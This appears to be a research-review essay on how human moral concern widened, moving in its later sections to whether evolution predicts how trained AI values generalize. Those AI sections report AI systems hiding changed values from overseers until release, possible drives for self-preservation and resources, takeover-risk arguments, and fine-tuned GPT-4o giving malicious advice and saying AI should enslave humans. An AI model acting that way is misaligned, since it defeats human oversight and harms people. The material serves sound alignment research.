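Blunden and Lane argue that religion widened moral concern indirectly. From the fifth century, the Catholic Church restricted marriage between cousins, which weakened the clans that had organized much of European life. People then had to cooperate more with strangers, and those who seemed to follow universal principles made more trustworthy partners. The evidence is mostly correlational, and the timing is a problem, since Europeans expanded the Atlantic slave trade about a thousand years after the restrictions began. Religious conviction contributed more directly to abolition. Quakers and evangelical Christians led much of the British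 campaign, although slave owners also quoted the Bible to defend slavery.

The evidence for political pressure is better because the pressure came shortly before the changes it is supposed to explain. In 1792, nearly 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791, and France abolished slavery less than three years later. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt that began in December 1831, and Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833. Other events also influenced these decisions, including France's wars and a reform that gave more British men the vote. But the revolts made slavery harder to maintain, regardless of how legislators felt about the people who rebelled.

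Blunden and Lane's account helps explain why protest can work. People who claim to follow universal principles lose trust if they are caught breaking them, so excluded groups can embarrass them by pointing out the inconsistency. Having a vote may also matter, but the evidence that democracy makes people more universalist is tentative, according to *Moral Universalism*, an early version of Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden's global survey. Farm animals can't petition, vote or organize a revolt. They have so far gained less than enslaved people did, as we should expect if the demands of the excluded are an important cause of wider moral concern.

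### Did feeling change, or only law and conduct?

Laws and conduct can improve without any change in feeling. Branwen notes that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, and suggests that this is because traitors no longer threaten its survival. A legislator could vote for abolition because he feared another revolt, without sympathizing with the rebels. After 1865, many white Americans who had lost the legal power to own Black people worked to deny them the vote, which suggests that the law had changed more than their concern had.

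Feeling can also change without much effect on conduct. *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1997) reports that the great majority of Singer's students accepted duties to people far beyond their own society, but that many did not do all they thought they ought to. His students are not a representative sample, but many people who dislike cruelty to animals similarly fail to act on that view when they buy chicken.

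The best evidence that moral feeling itself widened comes from people who voluntarily made sacrifices for outsiders. In the early 1790s, according to the campaigner Thomas Clarkson, about 300,000 Britons gave up sugar grown by enslaved people. Most of them had never met an enslaved person and had nothing material to gain from abolition. Some may have joined to impress their neighbors, but that could only work if the neighbors already admired concern for people overseas.

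## Can reasoning extend evolved concern?

Many of the Britons who gave up slave-grown sugar had read pamphlets arguing that buyers shared the blame for slavery. Singer thinks reasoning can widen concern because people have to justify their conduct to one another. Many psychologists reply that people usually feel first and look for reasons afterward. Researchers have since tested whether arguments change what people buy and how much they give.

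### Singer's argument from impartial reasons

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer starts with people who live together and have to defend their conduct to one another. A dispute over food illustrates the steps of his argument:

1. A woman who takes extra food can't satisfy the others by saying that it is for her, because each of them could say the same.
2. She has to give a reason that doesn't depend on who she is, such as that she is ill.
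3. If illness justifies extra food for her, it also does so for any other member of the group who is ill.
4. Her reason doesn't depend on membership of the group either. A sick outsider has the same claim, and "he isn't one of us" is no better an answer than "he isn't me".

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who start to reason may end up further than they meant to go. He thinks moral reasoning leads to equal consideration for the interests of every being that has them, including animals.

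One of several possible objections is that the woman may give reasons only because her companions can punish her. If so, she owes no reasons to outsiders who can't punish her. Singer can answer that whether a reason is good doesn't depend on who hears it, but this won't persuade someone who only wants to keep the peace within their own group.

A principle can also apply to everyone and still favor one's own group. "All parents should put their own children first" lets outsiders favor their children just as we favor ours. Singer would ask for an impartial defense of this rule, such as that children do better when their parents are devoted to them. That defense would justify much favoritism, but not indifference to other people's children. Someone who thinks duties to family need no defense can refuse Singer's request. Finally, people can accept the whole argument without acting on it, as many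 of Singer's students did.

Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek also argue that evolution gives us a reason to distrust most moral beliefs, but not impartial concern. They think natural selection explains why we believe we owe more to our families, but not why we believe everyone's welfare counts equally. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, replies that the evolutionary explanations of ordinary moral beliefs are speculative, and that if a speculative explanation is enough to discredit a belief, we can construct one for impartial concern as well. This dispute is about whether impartial concern is correct, which doesn't depend on whether arguments for it change anyone's behavior.

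### Treating like cases alike

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a more modest kind of reasoning, called consistency reasoning, which starts from particular cases rather than a general principle. People notice that they have judged two similar cases differently and look for a morally relevant difference between them. If they can't find one, they revise one of the judgments, or the feeling or principle behind it. This often happens in conversation, when one person points out that another is excusing something they usually condemn.

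*Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) reprints an argument by Adriano Mannino that compares two cases. In the first, pressing a red button gives you $10 but exposes four children to a serious risk of malaria. Most people would refuse to press it. In the second, you already have $10, which would buy bed nets to protect four children from the same risk, and you keep it. Pressing the button and keeping the money both leave you with $10 and four children in danger.

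Pressing the button creates the danger, while keeping the money only leaves it in place. To test whether this difference matters enough, we can add a third case in which someone lets a nearby child drown to avoid ruining a $10 pair of shoes.

| Case | Does the person create the danger? | Are the children nearby? | Common judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the red button | Yes | No | Wrong |
| Letting a child drown to save $10 | No | Yes | Wrong |
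| Keeping $10 instead of buying nets | No | No | Acceptable |

The bystander at the pond didn't create the danger either, so not having created it can't by itself make it acceptable to keep the money. Distance alone can't either, since it doesn't excuse pressing the button. Someone who wants to keep all three judgments could say that the pond is a rare emergency in which nobody else can help, whereas the need for bed nets never ends. They would then have to check whether they accept this principle in other cases. If they don't, they should revise their judgment that keeping the money is acceptable, and they may come to feel uneasy about keeping it.

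In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, Schwitzgebel (2025) finds a similar method in Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. The method starts with concern someone already has for a nearby individual and extends it to others who are similar in the ways that matter. King Xuan of Qi, who had slaughtered people in a state he conquered, once spared an ox because he couldn't bear its frightened look. Mengzi told him that a king who could pity an ox could also care for his people.

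But the king could also have become consistent by ceasing to pity oxen. Schwitzgebel credits this objection to the translator Bryan Van Norden, who notes that people who want only to be consistent can care less about nearby cases instead of more about distant ones. The outcome therefore depends on which judgment a person is less willing to give up. It may also depend on which case the person considers first, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that the order of cases affects even professional philosophers' judgments.

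### Haidt's challenge

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reason about morality more like a lawyer defending a client than a scientist looking for the truth. The brother-and-sister story that Railton discusses comes from Haidt's research. Participants who condemned the siblings often kept doing so after the interviewer had answered each of their reasons, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and takes it as a sign that the reasons didn't produce the judgment.

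The behavior of ethics professors gives his view some support. If reasoning about morality made people behave much better, ethicists should behave noticeably better than other professors, but Schwitzgebel reports that they behave about the same on a wide variety of measures. Among professors who gave anything to charity in 2008, ethicists reported giving 3.7% of their income, and those outside philosophy reported giving 3.6%.

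Haidt accepts that arguments can change minds. He thinks people rarely reason themselves out of an intuition on their own, but that one person can change another's judgment by giving them a new intuition. Evidence that an argument changed behavior therefore doesn't refute him unless it also shows that the argument worked through reasoning rather than through a new intuition.

### Ethics classes and meat

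Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. According to Scientific American, the students read an article, with an optional short video, and then had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers compared anonymized campus restaurant receipts from before and after the class, without the students' knowledge.

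Receipts were available for 495 students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% to 45%. It stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. The students didn't know that anyone was examining their purchases, so those who bought meat less often were probably not just trying to please the researchers. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group (UC Riverside, 2020).

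The video makes the result harder to interpret, because pictures of animals might have changed behavior on their own. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism but showed only half of them footage of factory farms. Students again bought less meat afterward. Their opinions changed about as much without the footage as with it, though meat purchases may have fallen more among those who saw it.

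In a University of Kansas press release that the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes, Cokelet called the first study evidence that "reason can be in the driver's seat for some people". That seems fair, but some students may have changed their diets to fit in after hearing one another's views in the discussions.

### Arguments for giving to charity

The first experiments on donations favored Haidt. In *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022), Schwitzgebel describes work with Christopher McVey and Joshua May in which participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Some first read the true story of Mamtha, a girl whose family had been freed from slavery in a sand mine with a charity's help. Others read an argument like Singer's, both the story and the argument, or a passage from a physics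 textbook. The story increased donations, but the argument had no detectable effect alone or when added to the story. Across five experiments, arguments had weaker and less consistent effects than stories.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether the arguments were not good enough, so they held a contest for a better one. They received about 100 entries, tested 20 and then retested the best five on new participants. All five beat the physics passage. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Singer say that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They then ask readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. A parent who would pay $25,000 but refuses to give $25 treats a stranger's child as less than a thousandth as important, a ratio few people would defend.

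*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) tested an argument based on the drowning child against a picture and short description of Aisha, a girl in Chad. The 975 participants could promise to donate part of a $100 prize if they won it. The table gives average donations in all three projects.

| Experiment | Prize | No appeal | Argument | Story or picture |
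|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamtha's story | $10 | About $4 | About $4 | About $5 |
| Contest finalists | $10 | $2.58 | $3.32 to $3.98 | Not tested |
| Drowning child and Aisha | $100 | $35.66 | $41.83 | $45.51 |

Lindauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the argument and the picture, and combining them did no better than either alone. The argument's advantage over no appeal was significant only on a one-sided test.

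Some arguments can therefore increase donations, at least when people make a single decision about money they might win. But these experiments don't show that the reasoning caused the increase. Lindauer and colleagues' argument and their emotional appeal began with the same paragraph about children who lack safe water and health care. The comparison group read nothing, so that paragraph alone might have raised donations.

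A larger experiment tested all 90 usable arguments from the contest on about 9,000 people. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that arguments worked better when they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve or emphasized that a small cost could bring a large benefit. Answering objections didn't help, although it should have helped readers who were weighing the reasons. The participants may have responded mainly to facts about whom they could help and how cheaply.

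Six of the 90 arguments extended concern from a nearby person to a distant one, as Mengzi did. People gave $3.86 after reading these and $3.38 after the rest, but an independent coder picked out the six only after the experiment. Eight arguments asked readers to take another perspective, for example by imagining that they didn't know what position they would have in society. These did no better than the others. Five arguments mentioned human evolution, and some of these used it to explain why people neglect distant strangers and urged readers not to. Donations after these five were above average, but *What types of argument convince people* (2024) warns that all five had other features that seemed to increase donations.

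### Bloom's case against empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people would do more good if they relied less on empathy, by which he means feeling what another person seems to feel. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to us, and neglects everyone else. He argues that it is insensitive to the difference between a hundred victims and a thousand. It can also make people cruel, because those who share a victim's pain may support excessive revenge. Bloom prefers reasoning together with compassion, which he describes as caring about others without sharing their feelings.

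Part of this case now looks weaker because large replications have not found that people give more to one identified victim than to many. Bloom's proposal also raises the question of whether people who do an unusual amount of good for strangers are less empathic than others.

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ (usually a kidney) to a stranger, and 176 people from the general population. Effective altruists are members of a movement that uses evidence to find the most beneficial ways to help. They said they gave away about 16% of their income, compared with about 10% for the organ donors and about 4% for the general population group.

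Effective altruists did better than controls on most tests of reasoning, but they did not score higher on empathy and were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Organ donors reported more concern for people in need than either effective altruists or controls did. Yet both groups of altruists favored effective charities over ineffective ones more often than controls did.

Law and colleagues found that empathy and reasoning each predicted impartial helping on several measures, even after adjusting for the other. For example, effective altruists and organ donors who scored higher on either one chose effective charities more often. When the model allowed the two traits to interact, effective altruists and controls who reasoned better reported giving less of their income, whereas higher empathy did not predict significantly less helping in any of the models.

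Law and colleagues conclude that arguments against empathy may be misguided, but their evidence bears only partly on Bloom's claim. Their combined empathy score measured concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions and a lack of psychopathic traits. Bloom doesn't object to any of these, and the first is close to the compassion he recommends. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that greater empathy or better reasoning would make someone more generous. For example, years of helping strangers might change how people describe their own feelings.

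### It is easier to lower empathy than to raise it

If empathy does help, can people learn to feel more of it? Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025), in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, ran five experiments with 4,776 Americans. Participants read a few sentences saying that empathy is unlimited, that it is limited, that people can increase it, or that society values it. They then read about people in need, such as Syrian refugees.

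None of the messages reliably raised empathy above that of the control groups. The message that empathy is unlimited usually changed what people believed about empathy, but not how much they felt. The message that empathy is limited often reduced empathy. In the first experiment, people who read this message rated their empathy at 5.07 out of 7, compared with 5.50 in the control group. Effects on donations were inconsistent.

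The last experiment included families who had voted for the participant's own party or for the other one. People normally felt more for their own side, but the gap nearly closed among those who had read that empathy is unlimited. They felt somewhat less for their own side than one of the two control groups did, and no more for the other side than either control group did. This resembles the outcome Van Norden warned about, in which people treat two groups more equally by caring less about one of them.

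*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020), a meta-analysis of 85 papers, found a similar asymmetry. Telling people to stay objective reduced their concern for someone in distress, while telling them to imagine that person's feelings didn't significantly increase it. People may already feel concern when a suffering person has their attention, which would leave little room for an increase. Longer training may achieve more. McAuliffe and colleagues cite two research groups that found compassion training made people more helpful.

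### A new motive or an old one redirected?

Reasoning might extend concern in two ways. It could direct sympathy that people already have toward someone they had overlooked, as Mengzi tried to do with the king. Or it could appeal to a separate motive, such as a wish to be able to justify oneself, which could lead people to help strangers they feel little sympathy for. This wish might also have evolved, since people who can't justify their conduct lose others' trust.

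The donation experiments fit the first possibility slightly better. In Lindauer and colleagues' experiment, people who read the argument gave more than those who read nothing, but the two groups reported almost the same sympathy for poor children (4.07 and 4.09) and a similar sense of responsibility to help them. The argument may have led its readers to act on concern they already had. But both groups answered these questions after deciding how much to give, which may have affected their answers.

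Law and colleagues' controls also fit this possibility. Among those with high empathy, better reasoners cared more about how much good a donation does, while among those with low empathy, better reasoners cared less about it. This result was exploratory, one of many the researchers examined, and it needs repeating. A stronger test would first measure people's sympathy and their wish to be consistent, then give half of them an argument. If arguments only redirect sympathy, they should have little effect on people who have hardly any, however much those people want to be consistent.

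The effective altruists show that people can give a great deal to strangers without unusual empathy. But their empathy was close to average, so they don't show that reasoning can replace concern. Someone who would walk past the drowning child can reject the premise of the comparison with distant children and consistently help neither. Singer's original argument might still persuade such a person if they care about justifying themselves to others. If they don't, a law or the risk of losing their reputation may be the only thing that gets them to help.

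## Is human morality good evidence about how AI values will generalize?

People can reason their way to caring about a distant child because they already care about a nearby one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to train that initial concern into a system, and they also need it to extend to new situations in ways they would approve of. Humans are the best-studied example of intelligent creatures whose values formed in one setting and now operate in another, so both pessimists and optimists about AI cite the human case.

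### Training objectives and learned values

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text or getting high ratings for answers. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps to improve the system's score on the training examples. The objective scores only behavior, so training can produce values, meaning the considerations that guide the system's choices, that differ from the objective.

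This is possible because training covers only some of the situations a system will encounter. A difference between the situations in training and those the system encounters later is called distribution shift. Suppose one system aims to benefit users and another to win their approval. If benefit and approval go together in 98% of training examples, training provides little basis for distinguishing the two systems. If that falls to 60% after release, the systems have reason to act differently in the other 40% of cases.

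Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish two mistakes that could produce the approval-seeking system. In goal misspecification, the objective is wrong, for example because the people rating answers reward flattery. In goal misgeneralization, the system pursues the correct goal in training but later competently pursues a different one. The evolutionary comparison mainly concerns misgeneralization. Chatbots that flatter their users are ambiguous evidence for misgeneralization because their training may have rewarded flattery.

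### Two ways to draw the comparison

| | AI training | Evolution | One person's lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights in a network | Genes in a population | Connections in a brain |
| What guides the change | Score on the objective | Reproductive success | Inborn drives, such as pleasure and pain, and errors in prediction |
| What results | The system's values | Inborn drives and, through them, human values | The person's values |

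In both human cases, the result differs from what the process favored. Selection favored reproduction, but people use contraception. Inborn drives reward pleasure, but most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed someone they loved. The second case is more reassuring because the person who refuses is protecting values learned from earlier experience.

### The pessimistic reading

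The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from evolution that training is unlikely to give AI systems the values their developers intend. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so selection produced an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel would need to understand winter, eating and mating to hide nuts as part of a plan to have descendants, and its ancestors had to survive long before any brain could understand those things. Similarly, selection could more easily produce a liking for sweetness than a concern for nutrition. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology gave them junk food.

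Contraception is a better example than food because bodies do regulate sugar intake, as the critics of the popular story about obesity pointed out. An earlier essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences describes how creatures that cared only about genetic fitness would behave. They would never have sex with birth control, and grandmothers too sick to be useful would kill themselves, but hardly anyone lives like this. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares also asks whether parents fundamentally care that their children have genomes.

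The argument is that selection optimized humans for genetic fitness, but humans don't pursue fitness as their goal, so an AI system need not pursue the objective of its training. Kaj Sotala objects to the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. If fitness only measures how strongly selection favors a trait, then selection optimized our ancestors for traits such as a sex drive and affection for children. People still have those traits, so Sotala thinks evolution may be evidence of robust generalization.

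In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell objects to the second step, arguing that humans have been enormously successful as measured by the number of copies of their genes. This is true so far, but more than half of the world's countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration. Past success at spreading genes also doesn't show what people are aiming at.

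These objections don't refute a modest version of the argument. A single example is enough to show that a process that selects for one result can produce minds that care about something else. Yudkowsky and Soares need a much stronger claim, that training will probably produce values so alien that a very powerful AI system would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

### The hopeful reading

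Optimists point out that sympathy, which evolved in dealings with relatives and partners, now leads some people to give a kidney to a stranger or campaign for animals that can never help them in return. Selection didn't favor extending sympathy in these particular ways. An AI system that learned to treat its users well might likewise treat others well, including people and animals that never appeared in its training.

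Both readings rely on cases where people depart from reproductive fitness, the objective of natural selection. Donating a kidney departs from it as clearly as using contraception does. Optimists call the donation a success because they judge it by a moral standard. But AI developers are in the position of natural selection, so the equivalent of the donor is a system that acts on values they didn't train it to have. Developers would welcome this only if they happened to share those values.

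The human record is also less encouraging than the donor suggests, because people's moral concern has narrowed as well as widened, and it depends on their circumstances.

In another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human kindness had causes an AI system would lack. They guess that our ancestors predicted other people's behavior by using their own brains as models. This machinery wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI system has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain in another way. They add that culture mattered too, since Christian universalism helped end slavery.

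Even if this history is right, it describes one route to kindness and doesn't rule out others. But it does weaken the assumption that any intelligent system will take such a route.

### Is evolution the wrong comparison?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that we should drop the comparison with evolution altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that AI abilities will jump ahead of methods of controlling AI, much as human abilities increased sharply within a tiny stretch of evolutionary time.

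Pope explains the jump in human capabilities with rough arithmetic. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the species' genes only slightly in that time. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once culture let humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution alone allowed.

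Developers train AI systems with gradient descent, which directly changes the network that makes the decisions. They don't run a learner for billions of steps, delete it and then slightly adjust its design. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying car safety at a company that used landmines as hubcaps. He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research, but through a different mechanism.

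This is a strong reply to the prediction of a sudden jump, but it doesn't settle the question about values. Direct changes to a network can still produce the wrong values if several sets of values fit the training examples equally well.

A more important difference for values is that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. They therefore couldn't differ in how much they cared about it, and selection can only act on differences. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that a language model can already define fitness and describe what its developers want. Understanding an objective doesn't guarantee caring about it, since many people now understand fitness and still use contraception. But they learned about fitness after their other values had formed, and nobody rewarded them for pursuing it, whereas developers can reward a model for acting on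 its concept of human welfare.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, also prefers the comparison with a person's lifetime, but he finds it less reassuring. He traces compassion, spite and the sense of justice to inborn social instincts, which moral movements draw on. A system without anything like these instincts could understand a moral code but have no motive to follow it. Byrnes also doubts that social pressure would supply the motive. It can make cooperation advantageous, but it wouldn't make an AI system care about humans if the system didn't already.

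His reply makes the choice of rewards crucial, and on that point breeding may be a better comparison than evolution or childhood. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, much as developers choose what to reward, whereas parents can't stop a child's brain from sometimes rewarding cruelty. Dogs have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But the same essay describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace humans with better owners. Real dogs live under human control, so their good behavior is weak evidence of what they would do with great power.

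Natural selection might also act on AI systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, describe Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. The comparison with breeding suggests that this depends on who does the selecting. Seizing resources should become rarer if developers discard systems that do it, but more common if it helps systems spread.

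### One species, judged by its own values

Human-level intelligence evolved only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows. Suppose one theory says that 50% of intelligent species come to care about outsiders, and another says that 1% do. If we examined one species at random and found that it cared, the odds would shift strongly toward the first theory:

new odds = old odds × (0.50 / 0.01) = old odds × 50.

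But we didn't pick humans at random. If only a species that cares about outsiders would ask this question, then every species that asks will find that it cares, whichever theory is true. The multiplier is then 1, and the human case is no evidence either way. But an uncaring species could also be curious about the subject, so the human case may still be some evidence, though less than if we had picked humans at random.

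The judgment that human values turned out well has a similar weakness, because people judge their moral history by the values it produced. Yudkowsky and Soares do this too when they call human empathy a "glorious accident" while arguing that training can't be trusted to repeat it. We can avoid some of this circularity by describing how human values changed without praising the change, for example by saying that some humans came to make sacrifices for outsiders. But our evidence would still come from only one species.

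The lifetime comparison offers billions of cases that researchers can observe today. People raised in different ways show how experience affects values. But people have very similar brains and inborn drives, so they are a poor sample of possible minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think such care is much less likely to appear spontaneously in AI. A critic in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* is unconvinced by the case for treating AI so differently from aliens. Neither side has data on aliens, and percentages like this one are guesses.

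### What developers can do that evolution could not

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including moral arguments that took people thousands of years to develop. Developers can also correct mistakes by penalizing an unwanted behavior when it appears, whereas selection couldn't act against a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral setting. Pope makes both points in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

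Each advantage has a limit. Human writing also contains cruelty and propaganda, and a model that has learned to predict this writing can imitate cruel people as well as kind ones. Retraining only helps with problems that people notice, and Dale and Saad warn that a system whose values have changed may have a reason to hide the change until after its release.

An AI system without human social drives has no inborn sympathy, but it also has no inborn envy or tribal loyalty. It may still pick up similar traits from text or training, and experiments on trained models are a better way to find out than further comparisons with humans.

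### Values with an evolutionary history

Even if developers could give a system exactly the values they chose, they would have to decide which values to choose. If they chose ordinary human preferences, they would include people's tendency to care mostly about those close to them. Dale and Saad examine what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for this choice. The premises of such an argument are that natural selection shaped a value and that selection doesn't track moral truth, and the conclusion is that the value is unjustified. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

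If an argument of this kind discredited every value, developers would have no values to aim for. Dale and Saad consider these sweeping arguments the least plausible, but narrower ones could still affect whose preferences count. For example, if people are biased against digital minds only because of the kinds of cooperation possible in the ancestral setting, a procedure that ignored those minds' preferences would rest on a discredited belief.

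AI systems may also encounter these arguments. Developers might train a system to reject speciesism (bias in favor of one's own species) on the grounds that it grew out of tribal feeling. The system might then reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, since a capable system could find or reconstruct them. If it first encounters them after release, its values may change while people are using it.

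Dale and Saad would rather have a system that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, as long as overseers can correct it. A mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, whereas people can make a missed improvement later. But a cautious system trained on common European opinion in 1750 would have been slow to condemn the slave trade.

They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. To test it, developers could show the members made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical.

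If each of three members wrongly voted yes 10% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If they always made the same errors, all three would wrongly vote yes 10% of the time. Dale and Saad's illustration uses three instances of GPT-4 trained to take different views, which might well share many errors.

### Extending concepts to new cases

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues that handling distribution shift well depends partly on doing philosophy well. Philosophers often test a definition against unusual cases. For example, they test the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by asking whether someone knows the time after glancing at a stopped clock that happens to be right. They revise the definition, or their judgment of the case, until the two agree. Familiar cases work like training data,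 and the philosopher has to decide how the concept applies beyond them.

There may be no single correct way to extend moral values. For example, Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and existing moral practice may not settle the answer. People can still want an AI system to extend their values in a way they would endorse, but consistency alone won't ensure that it does, as the case of King Xuan and the ox showed.

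Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to reason about such cases as humans would, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to. His main example is manipulation. A far more capable system could influence people in ways they don't understand, so they couldn't check each case themselves and would depend on the system to extend the concept of manipulation as they would want.

However, Carlsmith doesn't think a system's values have to match human values exactly. A system can see that killing everyone or lying about its motives is unacceptable without doing subtle philosophy, and it can often ask when it is unsure about a harder case. A system with a slightly different concept of honesty could still be honest whenever it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and expect small differences in values to become disastrous as systems gain power. The human case can't settle this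 disagreement, because nobody has seen what people would do with that much power.

### Which inferences survive

The human case supports the claim that a system can perform well in training without adopting the training objective, even if it later comes to understand that objective. It doesn't show how often this happens or how harmful the resulting values tend to be.

It also shows that concern can extend to beings who had no part in shaping it. Humans extended their concern by drawing on existing sympathy, and often on argument and on pressure from the people left out. Developers therefore shouldn't expect intelligence alone to lead an AI to extend its concern in this way.

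Finally, human concern can depend on cues and circumstances that people don't notice, so developers have reason to test AI systems in many different conditions. For example, competition between groups can make people favor their own side more. Developers can put an AI system in a similar contest and see whether it starts to treat outsiders worse.

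## What happens when trained AI values meet unfamiliar situations?

Researchers can train a language model, an AI system that produces text, and then see what it does in situations unlike its training, so they don't have to rely on comparisons with human evolution. These experiments show how trained values carry over to new situations in existing models, but they can't show how a far more powerful system would behave.

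### Values and surface features

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these all happen to be family doctors. An assistant will recommend any doctor who explains things well if it has learned what the patient values, but will recommend family doctors if it has learned only the surface pattern.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how models resolve this ambiguity. A model reads examples of a user's choices between two AI tools, in which one value always comes with one surface feature. It then predicts the user's choice after the features are swapped.

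| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

The examples support both answers equally well, so the prediction shows whether the model relies on the value or the style. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at 40%, and GPT-4.1 mini did worst at 23%. Forty examples worked no better than five. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 25%, apparently because the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The average was only 33% when the models were told to go by the underlying value.

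The models read the examples in a prompt and received no further training, so the test measures how they interpret new evidence rather than what training would teach them. Following the style isn't always a mistake, because someone who has picked the formal tool forty times may like formality. When people knew which value a user preferred, 91% of their predictions matched it. But they didn't have to infer the value from examples, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

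*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a similar reliance on wording in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. The models' moral ratings matched people's on 30 scenarios that were probably close to their training text. But when the researchers changed a few words, people's ratings shifted much more than the models' did. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns the same.

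### How bad conduct spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. Afterward, in conversations unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

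In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the misconduct did not spread. Because the assistant wrote the same kind of code in both cases, the difference probably comes from the intention the examples implied.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a strict definition of the effect. Fine-tuning must increase misbehavior on prompts outside the training subject, the misbehavior itself must concern other subjects, and the model must not merely have become less capable. The paper also warns that two models that misbehave equally often overall may do so in entirely different ways.

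Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread is also uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could largely predict where misconduct would appear. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the model's internal representation, the numbers a network uses to encode text. Questions closer to the examples drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They therefore dispute the common explanation that the model has acquired an evil persona. On their account, misconduct spreads to whatever the network represents as similar to the training examples, much as a mask triggers face recognition.

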